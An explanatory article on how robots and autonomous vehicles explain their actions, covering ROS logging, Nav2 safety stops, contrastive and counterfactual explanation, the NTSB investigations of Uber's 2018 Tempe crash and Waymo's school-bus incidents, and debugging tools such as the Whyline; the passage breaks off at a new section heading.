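# How robots explain their actions: debugging, failure diagnosis and justification

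## What it means for a robot to explain itself

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, delivery carts, camera drones and the humanoid machines that several companies are now building. When a robot does something unexpected, the people who built it, run it or are standing beside it want to know why. One branch of robotics research tries to get the answer from the robot itself or from software attached to it. This branch is young. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) reports fewer than 20 publications on robots and explanation for the year 2000, compared with more than 100 a year recently.

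Explaining a robot's action means saying what caused it. This is easy for a thermostat, which turns the heating on because the temperature fell below a set value. A robot's action is harder to explain because it depends on several sensors and many programs running at once, and there may be no record from the part that went wrong.

In an invented example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel along an office corridor stops, though the corridor looks empty, and drives on half a minute later. A visitor asks why it did that. The cause, which nobody present knows, was a loose end of packing tape that hung from the parcel in front of the robot's laser scanner until a draught blew it aside.

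### From sensor readings to motor commands

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. In the corridor, seeing starts with the laser scanner. It sends out a pulse of light, times the echo and computes the distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. Tape hanging 30 centimetres away returns the pulse after two nanoseconds. The measured distance doesn't show whether the pulse hit tape, a wall or a shin. The camera is mounted higher up, and its pictures show an empty corridor.

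Other programs combine these readings over time to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, and a planner uses the estimate to choose a route. Suppose this robot's mapping program discards laser readings from closer than half a metre because they usually come from the robot's own bodywork. Then the tape never enters the map, and the planner keeps sending the robot straight ahead.

Acting means turning the route into wheel speeds. On this robot, a separate safety program sits between the planner and the motors. Nav2, a package of navigation software, includes such a program, called Collision Monitor. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, describes it as a filter that passes speed commands through unchanged unless obstacle readings fall inside a zone around the robot, when it lowers the speed or sets it to zero. The stopping rule in Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* counts the readings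 inside the zone. Sample settings in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* extend the zone 40 centimetres ahead of the robot and set the threshold at four readings. The tape produced exactly four, so the safety program changed the planner's forward command to zero before it reached the motors.

These programs run at the same time but at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that, each second, detects objects about 30 times, updates its map twice, replans ten times and corrects its flight 200 times. The drone can therefore make a new plan using a map that is half a second old, so anyone reconstructing the decision has to know which version of the map the planner used.

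The programs usually work together through a common system for passing messages. The best known is the Robot Operating System, or ROS, which Gammelli and colleagues call the closest thing robotics has to an industry standard. ROS is a layer of communication software and tools, not an actual operating system. Each program, or module, does one job and publishes its results to a named topic. Any other module can subscribe to that topic, whichever module is publishing to it. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes the current generation, which developers rebuilt from the ground up because the first lacked features that commercial robots need.

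Since the modules talk in messages, an engineer can record the messages. The recording, with a time on each entry, is the robot's log (ROS users call it a bag), and TU Delft's *Recording data with ROS bags* lists debugging after the event among its uses. For the corridor stop, a log might look like this:

| Stage | What a log could hold | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Laser distances, camera images, wheel rotation | The fact that the nearby object was tape |
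| Estimate of the surroundings | The robot's position, a map of free and blocked space | The close readings that the mapping program discarded |
| Plan | A route straight ahead | Any reason for a stop |
| Safety check | The action "stop" and the name of the zone | The four readings that triggered it |
| Motor commands | A forward speed of zero | The reason for the zero |

The safety check's entry contains so little detail because Nav2's *CollisionMonitorState Message* defines only two fields, the type of action and the name of the zone. A ROS speed command contains even less detail, with six numbers for movement and rotation.

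Somebody has to choose beforehand what the log records, so it may lack even the middle column. According to ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data*, the standard tool saves the topics the user names, or all of them on request. Modules can also send each other direct requests, such as for an updated piece of map, but the log includes these only if the engineer has switched on a setting called introspection. Camera images are often left out. HippoCampus Robotics' *Recording Data Using Bag Files*, a guide for one laboratory's setup, tells users to omit them because they can overload the network. In the corridor, the laser scans would nearly settle the matter by showing four readings at 30 centimetres with clear floor behind them, while an engineer without the scans would have only a zone name and a string of zeros.

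A large log doesn't necessarily explain why a robot acted as it did. The ROS 2 tutorial includes a 48-second recording of a simulated turtle that a user steers from the keyboard. The recording contains 3,004 messages about the turtle's position and nine steering commands, which account for all its movement. A log of the positions alone would show where the turtle went but not why. The tutorial also warns that playing the commands back does not reproduce the path exactly, because small differences in timing change it. If this happens even in a simple simulation, replaying a log is unlikely to recreate a physical robot's failure in every detail.

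All this assumes a robot built from modules. Some newer robots run largely on one neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. A vision-language-action model, for instance, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, in some versions with written reasoning alongside. If such a network had stopped the robot, the log would hold the input images and the output speeds of zero. An engineer could also save the numbers inside the network, but none of them would be labelled "obstacle" or "route". In practice, engineers often wrap a learned controller in conventional safety programs, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, and a stop caused by those programs would be as easy to trace as before. Even a modular robot only gives an engineer more places to look, and none of them contains a record of the tape.

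### Finding the fault, stating the cause, defending the action

"Why did you do that?" can be a request for quite different things, depending on who is asking.

A developer is usually debugging, which means finding and correcting the root cause, the earliest fault or condition whose correction would have prevented the failure. Here the obvious candidate is the loose tape, but one could trace the failure further back to a tray that lets parcels overhang the scanner, or to a loading routine in which nobody checks for loose ends. Which of these counts as the root cause depends on how far back people are willing to look, and they tend to stop at something they can change, such as the tape for the mailroom or the tray for the designer.

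The operator, who has to keep the robot running, needs only a short explanation in the ordinary sense. "Something close to the scanner triggered the safety stop" is enough to send someone to look.

Bystanders often want to know whether the robot was right to stop, and may not care about its scanners. The fitting reply is a justification, which explains why an action was acceptable by appealing to a goal, rule or norm. "It stops whenever anything comes within 40 centimetres, because it shares the corridor with people" is a decent justification, even though it leaves out what triggered the stop.

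Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, illustrates justification with a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and at one point driving on the pavement. The driver later justifies this by saying that the danger to the friend's life outranked traffic law and courtesy. This justification is also the explanation, because the driver really did weigh those things. Langley would like robots to do the same, and conjectures that a machine able both to report its reasons and to follow social norms would need nothing extra to justify itself, though this has to be tested by experiment. The justification and the explanation can also differ, as they do for the corridor robot, whose safety program only compared a count with a threshold that someone else had set out of concern for people.

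Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people affected by an automated decision want to know why the outcome is right at least as much as how the system produced it. This is a position paper, and its main example is software for rating jobseekers, where much more is at stake than in a blocked corridor. Still, the point probably also applies to someone a robot has hit or nearly hit.

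An investigator for an insurer or safety agency, for example, needs to know both the cause of the robot's action and the justification for it, and has to keep the two separate. Suppose the robot stopped in front of a hospital bed and delayed it. Everyone might agree that it stopped because four readings met its threshold, but disagree about whether a threshold of four is too sensitive for a hospital. Or everyone might accept the rule while nobody can say what triggered it. The investigator needs to watch for a justification given in answer to a question about the cause.

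### Why this and not that

Someone who asks why a robot stopped doesn't want the whole causal history of the stop. Miller's review of the social-science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), notes that people are good at picking one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number and treating those as the explanation. Their choice depends largely on a contrast. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected, even if they never mention it.

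The unspoken part can cause trouble. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places; the questioner presumably wondered why he robbed anything. "Why did you stop?" is open in the same way:

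- Why stop rather than slow down? Because the readings fell inside the stop zone, and in Collision Monitor the most drastic response wins when several zones trigger at once.
- Why stop rather than steer around the obstacle? Because the safety program can only cut the speed, and the planner, which can steer, had no obstacle on its map.
- Why stop here rather than by the lifts? Because the tape had not come loose yet.

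Each answer is true but leaves out what the other two supply, so a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a bare one. *Explainable AI* credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the observation that one can answer a contrastive question fully by knowing only the difference between the two cases, without knowing every cause. For example, the first answer in the list holds whether the object was tape or a cat.

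To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three automatically generated plans and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They classed 89.9% of the total as contrastive questions about a particular decision. That figure deserves some caution, because the largest group, 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used", and almost any why-question fits that description. The participants were also looking at plans that worked, with a model they knew well. The finding that people ask "why" far more than "how" or "what" is better supported.

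If the user asks why the plan has A and not B, the software adds B to the problem as a requirement, plans again and compares the two plans. This method would fail in the corridor example. If the user asked why the robot waited instead of taking the east corridor, the planner might find that the east corridor takes three minutes longer. That would be correct, but it wouldn't explain the stop, which did not come from the planner. Somebody therefore has to establish that a plan was responsible for the robot's behaviour before using this method to explain it.

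A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the robot to act differently. For example, the robot would have driven on if three readings had fallen in the zone instead of four, or if someone had pressed the tape down. The developer can use the first explanation, and the mailroom staff can use the second. For robots, Marfil and colleagues add the condition that both the altered situation and the altered action should be physically possible. Following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, they also place counterfactuals at the top of a ladder of causal reasoning, above noticing regularities and predicting the effects of an action. Counterfactuals require working out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred, so the answer isn't in any log.

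### Faithful answers and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the action. "Four laser readings fell inside the stop zone" is a faithful explanation of the robot's stop. The visitor would find "Someone was in the way" easier to believe, but it is not faithful, and a speech module with only one stock phrase for stops would say it every time. A faithful explanation can be shallow, since the four readings alone do not lead anyone to the tape. It can also rest on an error about the world. If a faulty scanner had produced four false readings while the space ahead was clear, those readings would still have stopped the robot, and naming them would still be faithful.

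Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation must match the robot's real decision process. Langley accepts only insight into why the machine acted, rejects plausible stories made up afterwards, and concludes that opaque controllers learned from large training sets are inadequate. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, start from the non-expert user and make plausibility the goal. They argue that every explanation is an incomplete approximation of the real decision process, so the robot and user should aim for an account that makes sense to both. They have a point about completeness, since reading out laser distances to a visitor explains nothing. But leaving out details is different from naming the wrong cause. Papagni and Koeszegi themselves want the agreed account to cover the event's most likely causes, and a visitor cannot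 tell whether it does, so agreement is not enough for finding a fault or assigning blame.

There are two obvious ways to do better. One is to save the reasons at the moment of acting, so that nobody has to reconstruct them. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a social robot that stores a snapshot of the factors behind each choice of behaviour. The first version could explain only the robot's current behaviour, and a user study showed that it also needed to explain past behaviour, which is what the corridor visitor is asking about. The other way is to test the explanation with a counterfactual, by removing the thing it names, leaving the rest unchanged and seeing whether the action changes. If an engineer deletes one of the four readings from the recorded scan and runs the safety program again, it lets the robot through. This takes a minute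 for a rule that counts to four, but changing only one thing is much harder with a large network or a failure that depended on timing.

Real failures are messier than the corridor example. Sensor readings are noisy, and Gammelli and colleagues warn that errors which look repeatable on a test bench become hard to tell from random ones once the robot moves about. Some causes leave no reading. Marfil and colleagues imagine a robot that hits a pothole it never saw and tips over its load, so its sensors register the jolt and the fall but not the pothole. Modules that depend on the same sensor can fail together, each producing its own symptoms. A person or program also has to turn the numbers into words, and Marfil and colleagues count moving between numerical and symbolic descriptions among the most challenging open problems. The resulting explanation may be fluent and fit everything the listener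 saw, but still be false.

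## Two investigations of driverless cars: Tempe in 2018 and Austin in 2026

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo drove past a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. There was no collision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes, opened investigations into both cases. It has completed the Tempe investigation, and its report shows how much investigators can learn when a machine's log is nearly complete. The Austin investigation is still open. The decision to drive past the bus involved software, the wording of a question and a person in another state, and Waymo had already fixed what it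 believed caused such incidents.

### What the Tempe car recorded

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system that used a roof-mounted laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on its second lap of a test route and the system had been driving for about 19 minutes. Just under ten seconds before the crash, the car began accelerating from 35 mph because the speed limit had risen. It was travelling at 44 mph when the radar first detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

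Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements, which they used to build a timeline. They found that the movements matched the data in Volvo's own recorders. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
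| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | None |
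| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer round on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

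"Other" meant an unknown object. At no point did the system label her a pedestrian.

The car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph as it neared the pedestrian because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, under a plan the system had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Without the record of that plan, the drop in speed could be mistaken for a late, weak attempt to brake for her. The system also planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but a communication delay makes it impossible to tell whether this began before the operator took over.

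### Lost tracking history

The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on the object's label. It typically gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no set goal, but the system could predict a crossing from the person's measured movement as long as it kept detecting a pedestrian.

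Whenever the label changed, the system ignored the old tracking history and treated the object as new. At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label switched from "other" to "vehicle". With no earlier positions to use, the system predicted that the vehicle would stay put. Three tenths of a second later the label was still "vehicle", so the system combined the short new history with the usual goal for a vehicle and predicted travel up the left lane, alongside the car. Then the label changed again, and the system ignored that history too.

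All this time the woman was walking from left to right towards the car's lane. The sensors recorded her positions, which let the investigators draw her path afterwards, but the prediction software kept disregarding the positions that showed her crossing.

The timeline suggests that the lost history was only part of the explanation. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had some history and still predicted travel along the lane, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to move that way. That history covered only a few tenths of a second, which may have been too short to reveal that she was walking sideways, but the wrong goal the system assigned her probably contributed too. The NTSB names three conditions together: the system never identified her as a pedestrian, it dropped the history of relabelled objects, and it had no goal for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

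The report is less helpful on why the labels kept changing. In one passage the NTSB attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian to a design that took no account of jaywalkers. In another it says that the system could identify pedestrians but didn't predict that they would cross there, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The timeline lists the classifier's labels but doesn't show what made it switch from one to the next, so even this unusually detailed explanation goes no further than the general point that recognition is difficult.

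### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system classified an object partly in the car's lane as unknown and planned to steer round it. By 1.2 seconds, it predicted that a bicycle would be directly in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer round it. This met Uber's definition of an emergency, a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

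In an emergency, the system took no action for the first second, which the NTSB calls "action suppression". The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and compute another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although the system didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber justified the delay by saying that the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and the car would otherwise make violent manoeuvres for no reason.

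After that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The design did not let it brake hard only to reduce the speed of impact. In Tempe, the system began the alert and gradual slowing 0.2 seconds before impact.

The car's recorded speed 1.2 seconds before impact was 19.3 metres per second, and it covered about 22 metres in that time. Stopping from speed v in a distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, or roughly 8.4 metres per second squared in this case. The system's limit was 7, although police tests found that the car could manage about 9 on that road. Without the delay, stopping was just about physically possible, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly, and real brakes take time to do that.

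If Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the alert and the gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the car would still not have braked hard. If Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften a crash, the limit on how fast braking could build up would still have applied. Under that limit, the car could have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 metres per second, in 1.2 seconds. It would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

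The delay used up most of the time that was left, but when it began, the car was already too close to stop within all its limits. By the same arithmetic, it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the system was predicting that a bicycle would continue up the next lane.

### Tests of the Tempe explanation

Several organisations tested some of the counterfactuals that an explanation like this implies. Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

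This is decent evidence that better recognition would have saved her. It is much weaker evidence about the lost tracking history. Uber had also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, but that rule matters little if the software labels the object correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. After the crash, the company also let the software assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road, removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. Simulating the whole new version can't separate the effects of these changes. To isolate the effect of the tracking history, someone would have to run the old software with only that rule changed.

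Volvo tested another counterfactual, in which the XC90's own emergency braking was switched on. It was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also staged the encounter on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

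Investigators also checked the operator's statements against the records. She told them that just before the crash she was attending to the tablet displaying information about the driving system, and that her personal phone was in her purse. Data from the tablet showed no interaction at that time. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds to about one second before impact.

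The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. In its findings, it treated the changing labels as a limitation whose risks Uber should have managed. Someone who asked only why the car didn't brake would have arrived at a different root cause. I don't think either answer is a mistake, because an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and her response would have been unnecessary if the software had recognised a woman crossing the road.

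Investigators also needed company records and interviews, because the car's data could not show why Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, or why supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators at work.

### A recall and its diagnosis

Waymo's taxis have no operator on board. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped.

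The first public sign of trouble came in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past its extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can act on defects, opened an evaluation on 17 October. It had a media report of only one incident, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before.

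The Austin school district documented 19 incidents in a letter. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office cited that letter in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) and asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and would file a recall.

Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December for the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received a new version between 5 and 17 November. The company gave its diagnosis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which manufacturers report a defect. Waymo's software had long included features to stop the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could compute that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,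 and move off to clear the road.

According to the form, the system "reasoned that it should proceed". This phrase describes a step in the program that Waymo's engineers identified in October. The car did not produce the phrase at the time, although some newer driving models do produce such sentences.

This diagnosis gives a mechanism and accounts for the timing, since the August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September and the first event that Waymo traced to the problem happened on 22 September. It also leads directly to a repair. In the new version, getting out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. But the form contains no timeline like the one for Tempe, so readers have to trust Waymo's account of the mechanism. The new software also included unspecified "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour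 around school buses.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the events of 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance, through which people advise the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it.

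The agent's answer was wrong, and it probably allowed the car to go. A filing with California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, describes how, during a power cut, Waymo cars at dark traffic lights asked for confirmation and waited until an agent replied. If the cars treat school buses the same way, a "Yes" would have kept this one where it was. But the wrong answer doesn't explain why the software needed to ask, or why a one-word reply was enough to send the car past an extended stop arm.

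The car had stopped, so some part of its software had presumably triggered the stop. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) says that the passing traffic prompted the question. That is plausible, since drivers passing a bus are weak evidence that its signals are off. But the NTSB's own account gives only the order of events, which is not enough to establish that the traffic caused the question.

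The question is also a poor one because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" is the right answer if either is false. An agent who took it for a city bus would give the same reply as one who thought the lights were off, so the log would not show which mistake the agent had made. The question also left out what would follow from the answer. An agent might take more care over "May the car drive past this bus?" The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. If it was a still image, a flashing light might have appeared dark.

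In Tempe, the NTSB could state what label, prediction and plan the software had at each moment. Its published account of Austin relies largely on video from the bus, along with the question and the reply. This evidence shows which vehicles passed the bus and in what order, but not why the Waymo car passed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* list, updated in April 2026, shows the case as ongoing. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, mentions a wait of 12 to 24 months for the report.

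The missing data may well exist. A week before the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of every incident, including any remote assistance (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video, and a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. In effect, NHTSA was asking for a timeline like the Tempe one for each incident. Such a request is easier to meet if the company has kept the data, which is one argument for a legal duty to record them.

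Even a perfect software log would have a gap between the car's question and the agent's answer. Investigators have to ask the agent what happened in that time, and the Tempe operator's statements about her phone and tablet show why they should check the reply against what the agent's screen displayed.

### A repair as a test of the diagnosis

The incident on East Oltorf Street happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing its repair, and it was not the first since then. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those five may have involved the old version, because the update reached the cars gradually until 17 November. Another incident happened on 1 December, after the installation was complete, and the district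 took it as a sign that the changes "did not resolve the issue", according to a Reuters story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents in all by late January.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the filing that "a majority" of the incidents the agency identified in its earlier evaluation took place after 17 November 2025. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

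Continued failures still count as evidence, because a diagnosis implies a prediction. If cars passed school buses because the software put clearing the road above staying put, then cars without that priority should stop passing them. When repaired cars go on doing it, there are a few possibilities:

- The diagnosis was wrong, or it was right about some incidents and missed another cause.
- The diagnosis was right, but the new software did not remove the cause in every situation.
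- The repair or a later release introduced a new cause.

Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car, which rules out the simplest explanation, that some cars never got the repair. We can't tell from the failures alone which of the other explanations is right.

The January incident suggests that Waymo's recall report missed a cause. The car moved after a remote assistant had told it, in effect, that there was no school bus to wait for, and the recall report does not mention remote assistance. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to make way for the bus. Waymo could have been right about the September incidents, and have repaired that fault completely, while its cars continued to pass buses for another reason. This is a guess from one incident, and NHTSA has not published the causes of the others.

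A majority of the incidents could have come after the repair even if each encounter with a school bus had become much safer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, while the later incidents had much longer to accumulate. NHTSA's total counts are confidential, as Bot Mutiny points out. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to compute the rate of incidents per encounter. A falling rate would show that the repair helped, but not that the diagnosis was complete, since there would still be failures left to explain.

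Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received "no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports the same statement. If it is accurate, something may have improved in the spring. But it is weak evidence that the November repair worked, because it suggests that Waymo was still receiving citations some months afterwards. Citations are also a narrow measure, because somebody has to record the car and an authority has to issue the ticket. The first event in Waymo's recall report, on 22 September, led to no citation. Schools were also on holiday for part of the period since March.

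Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, expressed confidence that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and noted that none of the incidents involved a collision. The comparison has some basis, since five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning. But it is a justification, relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, and doesn't explain why one of them drove past a bus it had already stopped for.

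Both questions affect what a company should do while it tests a repair. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria should decide when a company takes its cars off the road after proof that its software is breaking traffic law. The answer depends largely on how much one trusts the diagnosis. Uber tested its new software on a simulation of the Tempe crash, and when it returned to public roads it drove only on a one-mile loop at 25 mph or less. Waymo installed its repair on about 3,000 cars in service and tested whether it worked around real school buses.

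If the incidents had stopped, that wouldn't have proved the diagnosis either, because the "other enhancements" in the same release might have stopped them. A better check is to look through the recordings of the later incidents for the mechanism described in the recall report. The repair was incomplete if, in any of them, the software computed that the car was obstructing a priority vehicle and the car then moved off. Any incident without that computation had a cause the diagnosis missed. For 12 January, an engineer could also replay the encounter with the agent's answer changed to "Yes" and see whether the car stays where it is.

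## The "Why did you do that?" button: answers from a program's own trace

Investigators had to piece together the timeline of the Tempe crash from a playback that Uber supplied. Much of that work follows a fixed pattern of starting from the action, finding the decision behind it, and then finding what the decision depended on. A program could do this search itself if it kept the right records while it ran. Several researchers and organisations have called for robots to have a button that does this. In 2019, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues presented a prototype in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*.

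The prototype is an adapted debugging tool. Programmers usually notice a bug because the program does something unexpected, and they have to explain that behaviour to locate the fault. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) therefore proposed a debugger that answers why-questions. If debugging and explaining are the same operation, a robot's programmer and its user can use the same mechanism. However, only the programmer can use the answer to rewrite the code, and the two want different amounts of detail.

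### Why is this line black?

The best evidence that such tools help comes from desktop software. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) describes the Whyline, a debugging tool for Java programs. The paper's example is a painting program of about 500 lines, with sliders for mixing red, green and blue, that painted in the wrong colours. Programmers with ordinary tools mostly searched the code for "color", got 62 matches in nine files and had to guess which ones mattered. In Ko and Myers's earlier investigations, developers' initial guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time.

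A Whyline user draws a stroke, quits the program, clicks on the stroke in the recording and chooses from a menu to ask why the stroke is black. While the program ran, Whyline recorded a trace of the steps the program took and the conditions that led to each one. It works backwards through this trace from the stroke to its colour, and then to the line of code that created the colour. In that line, the user can see that the program took its blue value from the green slider.

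Nine people, most of them self-described novices, found this bug with the Whyline in a median of four minutes. Eighteen self-described experts with ordinary tools had taken a median of ten minutes. The novices also tended to beat skilled programmers who had the Whyline, because they simply asked why the line was black, while the skilled programmers used the tool to check their own theories. In another trial, 20 master's students looked for bugs in a program of 150,000 lines. All ten Whyline users finished the easier task, but only three of the ten with a conventional debugger did. Four Whyline users finished the harder task, and nobody with the conventional debugger did. Ko and Myers warn that the samples were small and the range of bugs narrow, but the differences are large.

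The tool cannot detect that the colour is wrong. Its answers "only reason about causality", as Ko and Myers put it, so someone has to know that the blue slider should control blue.

The Whyline would also be hard to use on robots. It records so much detail that recording more than a few minutes of execution is impractical, and it slows interactive programs by a factor of two to eight. Most robots run programs that depend on real-time behaviour, and these programs may act differently when slowed down.

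### Programs made of beliefs and goals

A trace can be much shorter if the program works in larger steps. Hindriks applied why-questions to agent programs, whose building blocks are the notions people use to explain each other's behaviour:

- A belief is a statement the program currently treats as true, such as "the robot is at position (5,5)".
- A goal is a state the program is meant to bring about.
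- A plan is a rule with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. One might run: when the goal is to hold rubble, and the robot believes it is standing at the rubble, lift it.
- An intention is a plan the program has taken up and is working through.

Researchers call this the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI. The mental terms are a convenience, since a belief here is an entry in a list and may be false. On each pass through its loop, the program reads the sensors, updates its beliefs, picks an intention to work on, looks for plans whose trigger and condition fit, chooses one and carries out a step. In Gwendolen, the language Koeman and colleagues use, the program by default takes the first fitting plan in the order the programmer wrote them.

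Hindriks traces the behaviour of such a program to its beliefs and goals, which supply reasons for acting, and to the evaluation of its rules. Both are explicit in the program, so a debugger only has to track which beliefs, goals and rules the program used. In a robot, a program like this typically makes only the high-level decisions, such as where to go next or what to pick up.

### One block too many

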